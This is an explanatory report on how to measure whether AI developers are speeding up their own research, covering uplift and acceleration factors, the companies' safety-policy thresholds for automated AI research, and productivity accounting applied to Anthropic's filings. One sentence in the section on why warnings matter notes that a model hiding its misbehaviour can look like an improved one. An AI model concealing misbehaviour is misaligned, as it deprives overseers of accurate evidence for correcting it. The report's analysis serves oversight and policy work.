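# Measuring whether AI developers are speeding up their own research

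## What would it mean for an AI developer's research to speed up?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all frontier developers, and they now use their own models in the research that produces the next ones. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, write much of the code and help run experiments. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out clearly specified research tasks assigned by a person, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher up to several days.

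If this help makes AI progress faster, better models arrive sooner and provide even more help. To find out whether this has begun, how strong the effect is and how soon anyone could detect it, researchers first have to decide which speedup to measure. The phrase "AI is speeding up AI research" covers several quantities that can differ by a factor of five or more in the same company in the same year.

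### How a developer makes a better model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI developer's research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. An idea might be a change to the model's internal structure or a new way of choosing its training data. Researchers try it on small models first because full-sized runs are far too expensive to use on untested ideas. The computation used in these trials is called experiment compute.

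Ideas that survive go into a large training run, in which the model learns to predict text from a large body of data. The computation used to train the model is called training compute. One of the later training stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Staff then test the model and use it in their own work, often before the company releases it to the public. Through this internal use, the model can help with the next round of ideas and experiments.

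The inputs are researchers, experiment compute, training compute and data. The research produces compute multipliers, which are improvements that give the same capability for less training compute. A 3× multiplier cuts the training compute a developer needs to a third. Effective compute is training compute times all the multipliers found since some reference date, and more of it generally means a more capable model. A developer can also raise effective compute without any new ideas, by buying more chips.

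Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, includes an example with round numbers. Suppose training compute grows 3× and algorithmic efficiency improves 3× in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9×. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one. Because the gains multiply, effective compute would then grow 9 × 9 = 81× in a year, not 2 × 9 = 18×.

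### Faster tasks, more productive researchers, faster progress

Most claims about AI and research speed concern one of three quantities. The narrowest is how much faster a single task gets done with AI. Uplift is a broader measure, the factor by which AI multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time. The acceleration factor measures progress in the models rather than researchers' output. It is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period.

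Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 16 of them writing code and 24 reading, attending meetings, deciding what to try and interpreting results. If an agent lets her finish the coding in a fifth of the time, those 16 hours shrink to 3.2 and the whole week's work takes 27.2 hours. Her uplift is 40 / 27.2, or about 1.5.

Suppose everyone at the company has the same uplift, but the company has no more chips for experiments than it would have had anyway. Doing 50% more work will not produce 50% more compute multipliers, because researchers still have to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the pace of finding multipliers rises with the square root of uplift. An uplift of 1.5 therefore raises that pace by a factor of about 1.2, and multipliers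 contribute roughly 3.8× a year instead of 3×. Training compute still grows 3× a year, so effective compute grows about 11.4× instead of 9×, and the acceleration factor is only 1.1.

A task speed-up of 5, an uplift of 1.5 and an acceleration factor of 1.1 therefore all describe the same company. Other assumptions would give other numbers, but quoting the 5 as the speed-up of AI progress would greatly overstate it. For progress to double while training compute keeps growing 3× a year, multipliers must supply 27× a year, which is three times their old pace. Under the square-root rule, that takes an uplift of 9. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gets a range of roughly 4 to 9 this way. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

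Counts of activity measure the pace of progress even less directly. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's figure that agents do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. That figure doesn't show how much of the agents' work was worth doing, or whether any model arrived earlier because of it. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such measures, since research has many other bottlenecks. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from November, lists lines of code changed, experiments run and a capabilities index (one score for a model combined from many benchmarks) together as "outputs". Only the index measures how good the models are. Code and experiments are intermediate products, and a company could double both while its models improved at the old rate.

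The acceleration factor also has a weakness, because it doesn't identify what caused a change in pace. Progress can speed up because a company hired people or bought chips, and it can slow down even while agents get more useful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold to strengthen its safeguards. People at OpenAI also still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up a model, and a faster agent does not necessarily shorten those decisions.

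### A jump, a faster pace and a rising pace

Even a correctly measured acceleration factor can mislead if the period is short. For example, the developer with 9× annual growth might make one lucky discovery that gives it a 3× gain on top of its normal progress. Over the six months that contain the discovery, effective compute grows 9× instead of 3×, so the acceleration factor is 2. Measured over a full year it is 1.5, and over two years 1.25. The discovery puts the developer permanently half a year ahead of its old path but doesn't speed up its later progress.

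A lasting change of pace looks identical in those first six months, but the factor then stays at 2 and the gap to the old path keeps widening. The pace itself could also keep rising. With acceleration factors of 1, 2 and 4 in successive years, annual growth in effective compute would go from 9× to 81× to 6,561×. The term "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that help still more, usually refers to this last pattern.

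Cotra points out that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster research uses them up faster. Before AI helped much, developers offset this by hiring and adding compute, and progress stayed roughly steady. A constant uplift multiplies the workforce only once, after which labour grows at its old rate while the remaining ideas are harder. Without extra compute, the new pace lasts only if uplift keeps growing. Cotra therefore estimates that several months of doubled progress would take an uplift of perhaps 10, somewhat above the range that would start the doubling. So a permanent improvement in researchers' productivity may speed up progress only temporarily, and a steady doubled pace already implies that AI's contribution is increasing.

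### Why people want a warning

The main concern is that faster research leaves less time to respond to it. If a law takes two years to draft and pass, doubling the pace of research means that models advance by four years' worth of progress in that time instead of two. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions need years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that they may not speed up along with the research. They also think safety work may be harder to accelerate than capabilities work because safety is harder to measure; a model that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that has improved. Within the companies, agents produce more code and experiments for people to check, and there may be fewer people to check them.

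Faster research is not necessarily bad on balance, and Chan and colleagues leave that question open. AI might speed up cyber defence and the development of tools for supervising other AI systems, and AI agents leave detailed logs that human researchers do not. One reason OpenAI gives for building an automated researcher is that it could also work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, and Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown.

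Safeguards take time to build, so a warning that arrives just as research speeds up comes too late to be of much use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this as the reason for its lower alarm level. The company wants to have invested heavily in safety research and security before its models reach the higher level.

### The thresholds in the developers' own safety rules

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each committed in writing to treat some degree of research automation as a danger sign. If automation reaches the higher level in OpenAI's framework, for example, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's framework is the oldest, from April 2025. OpenAI said in August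 2026 that it would revise it, but was still applying its levels in November.

| Threshold | What someone would have to measure | Baseline | Size and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: full substitution | Whether models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers | Cost of the human staff | Cost within a factor of 5 |
| Anthropic: "dramatic acceleration" | Rate of progress in overall capabilities, and the cause of any change | The rate it would expect, and its fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions | Twice both rates; no minimum duration |
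| OpenAI: High | How much a model helps each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | As much as a very good mid-career engineer as assistant |
| OpenAI: Critical, by ability | Whether an agent is a "superhuman" research scientist | Human research scientists | No figure |
| OpenAI: Critical, by pace | Calendar time per model generation | Equivalent progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time, for several months |
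| Google: acceleration level 1 | Pace of AI progress, and AI's part in it | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster; no figure |
| Google: automation level 1 | Whether models can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Cost of the human team | Roughly equal cost |

Anthropic's test for acceleration is the most precise of these, but it still requires several judgements. The company has to compare new models with old ones on a single scale. It also has to pick the date at which AI's contribution became "significant". If it picks too late a date, the baseline will include some AI-assisted progress, which makes a doubling harder to reach. The baseline must cover at least three model generations, so Anthropic can't use one unusually good or bad release as the comparison. The policy sets no such minimum for the faster pace, and Anthropic may count a doubling that it only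 expects. The policy uses a looser condition to guard against a one-time jump, which is that a continuation of the trend should seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The threshold requires only that it be "plausible" that AI, rather than growth in headcount, compute or general productivity, is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. That low standard of proof seems sensible for an alarm, but it leaves much room for argument over whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic said in a share-offering document in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also had a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. The current version has none, though in it Anthropic concedes that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

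OpenAI's High level concerns uplift, so models could meet it without improving any faster. The fixed 2024 baseline is helpful in principle, but using it requires estimating what today's researchers would get done with 2024's tools on problems that have changed since. OpenAI has nevertheless classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High. Its system card for the model, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes it as the first at that level to be released to outside users.

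The pace criterion for the Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI illustrates a generation with the step from its o1 model to o3, and gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. It doesn't define "generational" or "several months". At one generation every four weeks, three new generations would arrive over three months before this criterion was met, so OpenAI is right to call it a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is the superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum critique from May 2026, fairly objects that models already outdo people at some narrow research tasks and that OpenAI gives no criterion for how much more a model would have to do to qualify. The critique also found that self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside body had evaluated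 for the GPT-5.5 system card.

Google's acceleration level is the vaguest. It applies once someone has used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result, so it too can be reached only after the acceleration has happened. The framework does not specify which years the historical rates come from. It allows Google to use evidence about its own progress alongside tests of its models. That evidence matters because Google expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into people's work, which a test of a single model could miss.

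A developer whose models were improving 1.6 times as fast as before, clearly because of AI, would arguably have crossed Google's threshold. It would still be short of Anthropic's threshold and far short of the pace OpenAI calls Critical.

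## Can the standard measures of a firm's productivity be applied to an AI developer?

To apply its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic has to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computing. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. When a firm's output rises, they try to work out how much came from adding workers and machines and how much came from using them better. Their methods can now be tried on a frontier developer, because Anthropic has filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a first public sale of shares. It filed the statement on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter accounts a week later.

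### Total factor productivity

A production function is a formula that relates a firm's output to its inputs. The most common one is:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly capital affects output. At α = 0.3, 10% more capital raises output by about 3%. A is total factor productivity (TFP). If A rises by 5%, the firm makes 5% more from the same inputs.

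Nobody can observe A directly. Robert Solow showed in 1957 how to calculate its growth as whatever the inputs leave unexplained:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose a furniture maker's output grows 10% in a year, while its machinery grows 8% and its hours of labour grow 4%. Machinery makes up 30% of its costs and labour 70%. The inputs account for 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 percentage points of the growth, so TFP grew by the remaining 4.8%. Cost shares can serve as weights because a firm in a competitive market keeps buying an input until the last unit brings in only what it costs. This remainder includes changes in know-how but also errors in the data, and it rises when a firm runs its machines for more hours instead of leaving them idle.

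For an AI developer, total factor productivity (TFP) has a clear advantage over output per employee. A company that hands engineering work to agents needs fewer engineers and more chips. Output per employee then rises even if the agents cost as much as the engineers did. TFP counts the chips as well as the people, so it rises only if output rises relative to the two combined.

### Research as a stock of knowledge

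The basic formula has no place for research, which costs money now and pays off over several years. In 1979 the economist Zvi Griliches proposed treating past research as another kind of capital. Each year the stock loses some of its value and gains the year's new spending:

knowledge stock = (1 − δ) × last year's stock + this year's research spending

The depreciation rate δ is conventionally 15%, so a firm that starts the year with a knowledge stock of $100 million and spends $30 million on research ends it with $115 million. Economists then use data from many firms to regress output on labour, ordinary capital and the knowledge stock, finding the weights that fit the data best. In a 2010 survey of such studies, Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen put the typical weight on knowledge at about 0.08, which means 10% more knowledge capital goes with about 0.8% more output. Researchers also have to exclude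 research staff and equipment from labour and ordinary capital to avoid counting them twice.

The knowledge an AI developer gains from research could lose anywhere between 15% and 80% of its value a year. A rate of 15% looks far too slow for the models themselves, since *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. But the research behind a model can stay valuable after the model loses its customers, because a compute multiplier found for one model usually goes on saving compute in the next.

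When research spending grows fast, the choice of depreciation rate (δ) matters less, but the rate also becomes impossible to estimate. If spending triples every year, the knowledge stock soon triples every year too at either rate, and stays about 30% larger at the slower one. An economist could therefore calculate the stock's growth without knowing δ, but couldn't separate the effect of accumulated knowledge from the effect of this year's spending.

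### Firms that expect to do well buy more

Managers know things about their firm's productivity that an economist can't see in its accounts. If they expect productivity to rise, they buy more inputs, and a simple regression then attributes some of the productivity gain to those inputs.

Suppose that doubling a developer's compute would by itself double its output. The developer expects new research methods to make its compute 1.5 times as productive, so it buys twice as much, and its output triples. An economist who compared it with a company whose compute and methods hadn't changed would conclude that doubling compute triples output, and would miss the 50% productivity gain entirely. This bias matters when measuring a speed-up from AI, because developers that expect one have an obvious reason to buy chips in advance.

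Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes published the best-known correction in 1996, in a study of American makers of telecommunications equipment. They assumed that, among firms with the same capital, the ones expecting higher productivity invest more. An economist who knows a firm's capital and investment can then infer the productivity its managers expected and include that in the regression, which gives the weight on labour. To get the weight on capital, they used the fact that a firm settled this year's capital in earlier years, so it can't be a response to this year's unexpected changes in productivity. They also corrected for the tendency of unproductive firms to close and drop out of the data.

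Many factories report no investment in some years, so in 2003 James Levinsohn and Amil Petrin used purchases of materials or electricity in its place. In 2015 Daniel Ackerberg, Kevin Caves and Garth Frazer found a flaw in both methods. If managers also choose how many people to employ based on their capital and expected productivity, then labour doesn't vary independently of those two, and the first regression can't estimate its weight. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer instead estimate all the weights together in the later step, using assumptions about when a firm commits to each input.

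None of these corrections fits Anthropic well. The company rents most of its computers, so it invests little in the accounting sense. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports investment of $482 million in the first half of 2026, against almost $9 billion of spending on compute. Rented compute is the natural equivalent of a factory's electricity in Levinsohn and Petrin's method, but the method requires that a firm expecting higher productivity can buy more straight away, and Anthropic often can't. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company has at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would supply.

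Some of Anthropic's compute is more flexible. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) notes that either side can cancel Anthropic's large contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. But Anthropic would rent more chips after a jump in either customer demand or research productivity, so its purchases can't show which of the two its managers expected.

### Revenue productivity and physical productivity

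Most productivity studies measure output by revenue because company accounts record sales in money rather than units. This gives revenue productivity, which equals physical productivity (units of output per unit of input) multiplied by price. If a firm raises its prices 10%, changes nothing else, and its customers keep buying the same amount, its revenue productivity rises 10%. If a firm doubles its output from the same inputs but competition halves its price, its revenue productivity doesn't change.

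The difference is large even for simple goods. In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied American producers of near-uniform products, such as concrete and block ice, for which they had data on physical output. The physically more productive plants tended to charge less, so revenue measures hid part of their advantage. Unlike a ton of concrete, an AI model also changes substantially from one year to the next.

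### What Anthropic's accounts show

The table below uses figures from Parekh (2026), in *AI*; EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026); Tully; and Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile that draws on the filing. Some entries are differences between published totals.

| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
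|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | about 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

Anthropic calls the last column "compute efficiency". In the first half of 2026 it also spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, according to Franzen. These lines group costs by what Anthropic bought, so they don't show research spending separately. Fried puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million, which implies a headcount of roughly 5,300. That ratio divides twelve months of revenue by the latest annual headcount, and the two may not match in a company growing this fast.

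A naive calculation takes revenue as output and uses two inputs, compute and all other operating costs. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14.0-fold, compute costs 3.83-fold and other costs about 8.3-fold. Compute averaged 62% of costs. With changes this large the formula has to use ratios instead of percentages:

14.0 / (3.83^0.62 × 8.3^0.38) ≈ 2.7

On this measure, Anthropic's productivity nearly tripled in a year, then fell by 11% in the next quarter. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 1.47-fold, while compute costs grew 1.78-fold and other costs 1.52-fold. The figures for that quarter's drop come from the same filing as Anthropic's warning about dramatic acceleration.

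Accounting explains much of the drop in measured productivity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's two main reasons for its operating loss, one of which is $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. These charges are not an input to anything Anthropic makes. Excluding them from the third quarter's costs would return productivity almost exactly to its second-quarter level.

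The other reason is $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under long contracts. If it cost 50% more, for example, the $5.0 billion bought only as much compute as $3.3 billion would have under a long contract. If the second quarter also contained no such rentals, the quantity of compute grew about 1.48-fold, almost exactly as much as revenue, rather than 1.78-fold. Any productivity measure for a developer should therefore measure compute by the number of chips, or the calculations they perform, rather than by dollars spent.

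Labour costs have a similar problem, because a company that pays staff partly in shares can record a higher cost for the same work when those shares become more valuable. Anthropic's stock-based pay and non-cash donations together came to about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026, judging by the gap between its adjusted and unadjusted operating results.

### Revenue does not measure research

Even with perfect input data, a standard productivity calculation would measure the wrong process. A developer's accounts mostly describe how it earns revenue from finished models, using additional compute and a sales force. A speed-up in research would happen earlier, while the company is still making the models.

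Much of Anthropic's growth came from winning customers. Tully reports 11,900 companies each paying it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. Better models surely helped, but these figures can't separate the effect of faster research from that of businesses starting to use what models could already do.

Competitors also affect revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slower third quarter to a strong rival model from OpenAI and to customers' complaints about several of Anthropic's own models, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Anthropic could have been improving its models faster than ever then and still have lost customers to a company that was improving faster. If every developer doubled its pace at once, competition could force them to pass the whole gain on to customers as better models at lower prices, and no developer's revenue productivity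 would have to rise.

The rules for booking revenue add to the difficulty. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay for its models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as revenue, then records those companies' share as a sales and marketing cost. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through such marketplaces, according to Fried. A developer that booked only its own share would report lower revenue for the same sales.

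### Prices and quality

The usual way to correct revenue for price changes is to divide it by a price index. Anthropic has supplied part of the data for one. Price reductions on new versions and contract discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Adding that back raises third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%.

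That adjustment ignores quality. If a new model costs the same as the old one and does far more, its price has effectively fallen. Statisticians account for this in computers and cars by estimating what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or engine power. For AI models they would have to price capability, and the results differ enormously between tasks. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Anthropic's 14-fold revenue growth would become 126-fold growth in output using the low figure and 12,600-fold using the high one, so the choice of price index would affect the result far more than anything else in the calculation.

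Measuring output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, avoids relying on prices but ignores differences in quality. Sacra lists output from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $50 per million tokens and from the smaller Sonnet 5.5 at $10, but a token count treats the two as equal. The count also falls when models become more efficient. If a job that took one model a million tokens takes its successor 400,000, the customer gets the same result but measured output falls by 60%.

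An economist who wants a physical measure of a developer's output has to know how much better this year's models are than last year's. Calculating an acceleration factor requires the same quantity, and revenue adds little to it.

### Research compute and compute for customers

A measure of research productivity also has to separate the inputs to research from other inputs. Anthropic's figure for compute spending combines experiments, training and running models for customers, so Sacra warns against reading the ratio of revenue to compute as a profit margin on sales.

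The best available split comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports from December 2025, before the filing. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, including training, and $2.7 billion on serving customers, or 60% and 40% of the total. The estimate is plausible because its total of $6.8 billion is close to the roughly $7.4 billion that the accounts imply for the year. But the split may have changed in 2026, when revenue grew much faster than compute. If research still took 60% of Anthropic's compute in the first nine months, its annual rate of spending on research compute was 3.7 times the 2025 level. If the share had fallen to 30%, the rate was only 1.8 times that level, so the growth of the most important research input is uncertain by a factor of two.

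AI agents blur the split further. When Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code for an experiment, the chips running Claude do work that an engineer would once have done. A company might record the cost of those chips as research compute, general computing or part of the pool that serves customers. Moving the cost between these categories would change measured research productivity even if the research stayed the same.

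### Too few companies, and too few years

The corrections for input choice were designed for data on hundreds or thousands of factories, but Anthropic's amended filing contains only seven quarters of data. A regression with a constant and weights for compute, labour and knowledge has four unknowns, which leaves only three more observations than unknowns. Revenue, compute and staff have also risen together, so very different sets of weights would fit about equally well. Anthropic proposed to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A listing would require the company to publish quarterly accounts, but these would add only four observations a year.

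Other developers' figures don't solve the problem. Epoch AI sorts developers' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest. It could separate out staff spending for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but not for Anthropic. According to their prospectuses, however, both Chinese companies spent several times their 2024 revenue on research, so revenue would be an even worse measure of output for them than for Anthropic.

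Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published accounts for far longer, but with much less detail on AI. Its annual report gives one figure for research and development, about $49 billion in 2024, which covers Search, Android and driverless cars as well as Gemini. Alphabet puts the development of its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", along with some corporate costs, so the report doesn't show what Google DeepMind spends. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but Parekh expects it to in 2027.

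Pooling these companies would also require them to be independent of one another. Griliches recognised that firms benefit from each other's research, and in AI one developer can train a model on the answers of another's model. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its terms or policies, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to such copying. If they are right, Anthropic's research spending would raise a rival's output as well as its own, and the sales to the copier would count as Anthropic's output.

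### Which parts still work

Growth accounting still works if output is measured as the pace of research instead of revenue. Suppose a developer finds compute multipliers twice as fast as it did two years ago, with 1.5 times as many researchers and 3 times as much experiment compute. If labour and compute matter equally, the added inputs alone would have raised the pace by a factor of √(1.5 × 3), or about 2.12. Research productivity would be 2 / 2.12 ≈ 0.94 times its old level, so the doubling would not be evidence of a net gain from AI. AI may still have helped by making up for ideas getting harder to find.

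The weights are disputed, and data from a handful of companies can't determine them, but anyone can repeat the calculation with different values. Research productivity in the example rose by 16% with a weight of 0.8 on labour and 0.2 on compute, but fell by 23% with the weights reversed. The data can support a range like this, though it is less satisfying than a regression estimate. The calculation requires only three series from each developer: research staff, experiment compute in physical units and the pace of improvement. Company accounts supply none of these directly, though they limit how much a developer can have spent on research compute. They may also miss unrecorded investment, such as the time staff spend reorganising their work around agents.

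The problem of input choice remains, since developers buy chips when they expect to use them well. Chip shortages could help with this problem, although they spoil Levinsohn and Petrin's method. Franzen notes that Anthropic's contracts don't guarantee delivery on its preferred schedule. When a data centre opens three months late because of a construction problem, a developer has less compute for reasons unrelated to its researchers' productivity. If its experiments slow sharply in those months, compute was the constraint, but if they barely slow, the constraint was probably labour or ideas. A developer's own logs would contain enough detail for this comparison, while its quarterly accounts would at most show a dip in spending.

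## Why might a real gain in productivity not appear in the figures?

When researchers spend a month reorganising their work around agents, their company gains something of value, but its accounts show only a month's salaries. Economists call this intangible investment, meaning spending on new working methods, software, training and other non-physical things that bring benefits later. Companies mostly record it as a running cost, so in a year of heavy intangible investment, a company seems to produce less than it should from its normal inputs. When the new methods later raise output, the accounts contain no asset to explain the rise, so the company looks more productive than it is.

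In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after the shape of the error over time, with measured productivity too low at first and too high later. They expect it with general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which are useful almost everywhere but require firms to change how they work. If AI is also a general-purpose technology, a developer could already be getting a real gain from its AI agents while its productivity figures stay flat.

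### The size and direction of the error

The error follows from the growth accounting in the previous section. Let Y be the output a company records and I its unrecorded intangible investment, so total output is Y + I. Let s be I's share of that total. Let R be the stock of intangible assets from past investment, and a its output elasticity, the counterpart of α for ordinary capital.

Total output grows at the weighted average of its two parts:

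growth of (Y + I) = growth of Y + s × (growth of I − growth of Y)

That growth must also equal the sum of its causes:

growth of (Y + I) = true productivity growth + a × growth of R + contribution of recorded inputs

An economist who sees only the company's accounts measures productivity growth as the growth of Y minus the contribution of recorded inputs. Combining the two lines gives:

measured growth = true growth + a × growth of R − s × (growth of I − growth of Y)

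The middle term is an input the economist missed, and the last term is missed output. In the example below, true productivity grows 5% a year throughout, with s = 0.05 and a = 0.1.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of intangible investment | 100% | 20% |
| Growth of recorded output | 20% | 20% |
| Growth of the intangible stock | 10% | 40% |
| True productivity growth | 5% | 5% |
| Missed input | + 0.1 × 10 = 1 | + 0.1 × 40 = 4 |
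| Missed output | − 0.05 × (100 − 20) = −4 | − 0.05 × (20 − 20) = 0 |
| Measured productivity growth | 2% | 9% |

Measured growth more than quadruples while true growth doesn't change. The extra growth in the later period is the return on assets that the company built earlier, but anyone who saw only the last row would probably mistake it for a breakthrough. The early error can also make measured growth negative. If intangible investment had grown 160% instead of 100%, measured productivity would have fallen by 1%. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, an earlier book chapter by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), warned that AI could have this effect on some national statistics.

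The example simplifies in two ways. It holds s constant, although intangible investment's share of output rises when that investment grows faster than output. It also assumes that the economist weights recorded inputs correctly, whereas the standard method credits recorded capital with all income that doesn't go to labour, including what the intangible assets earned. Under the standard method, the error disappears once investment, output and both kinds of capital grow at the same rate, so a company can have very large hidden assets and still have accurate productivity figures.

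### Electric motors and computers

The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Factory productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

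This case supports the idea that a technology raises productivity only after firms reorganise. The factories didn't become more productive until their owners rebuilt them, so most of the delay was not a measurement error. An AI developer with flat figures could be in the same position, with agents that would be very useful if the company were organised differently.

Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the United States grew by an average of 3.3% a year from 1998 to 2005, compared with 2.1% from 1947 to 2018. Growth then slowed to an average of about 0.8% a year from 2011 to 2018. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute the surge primarily to America's role in the global information technology sector, though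 it is often seen as the delayed result of two decades of investment in computers. If they are right, much of the surge came from making the technology rather than from learning to use it.

The estimates in the first version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) fit this history less well than the name "J-curve" suggests. The gap between measured and corrected productivity becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark, so hidden investment does not explain the paradox he noticed. The correction also raises productivity growth during the 1995–2004 surge from 1.63% to 2.53% a year. On these numbers, the official figures understated productivity growth in the years when the rewards were supposedly arriving.

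### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

To correct the official figures, economists need to estimate unrecorded investment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do this using firms' stock market values. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of computers and has spent another $50 million training people to use them. Its accounts list only the computers as an asset, but investors who expect the training to pay off will value the two together at about $150 million. The firm then has $1.50 of market value for each recorded dollar of computers, and the extra 50 cents is an estimate of the unrecorded asset. With data on many firms, a regression of market value on recorded assets estimates how much market value goes with each recorded dollar of each type of asset.

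Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the regression for research and development on more than 660,000 observations of American listed companies from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of research capital was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value, compared with almost exactly one dollar for each dollar of total assets. Despite this large multiplier, the correction to productivity growth was close to zero, because research investment had grown steadily for decades.

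They had no comparable company data for software and computer hardware, so they assumed a multiplier of 10, guided by a 2002 study that had found about 12 with a standard error of 4. Under that assumption, software alone put true US productivity 18% above the official level at the start of 2017, and the gap was still widening because software investment kept growing fast. Hardware investment had slowed, so its effect had begun to run the other way, overstating productivity growth by about 0.2% in 2016.

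The total is sensitive to such choices. The 2018 version put true productivity at the end of 2017 22% above the official level, but the published 2021 article gives 15.9%. The 2021 figure covers only hardware and software, but leaving out research doesn't explain the difference, because research contributed almost nothing to the 2018 figure.

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. It uses separate multipliers for buildings, machinery, research, software and organisational capital, which is a proxy for working methods based on administrative spending. The paper estimates that official figures understated US productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software, and by up to 1.6 points in 2019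 because of software, research and organisational capital combined. The errors in the other four countries were much smaller. The US curve stays below zero for almost the whole period, so it shows the dip of the J without the rise. The UK curve shows a small rise after 2018, and the paper cites earlier work that found at least two complete J-curves in Japan's computer-intensive industries.

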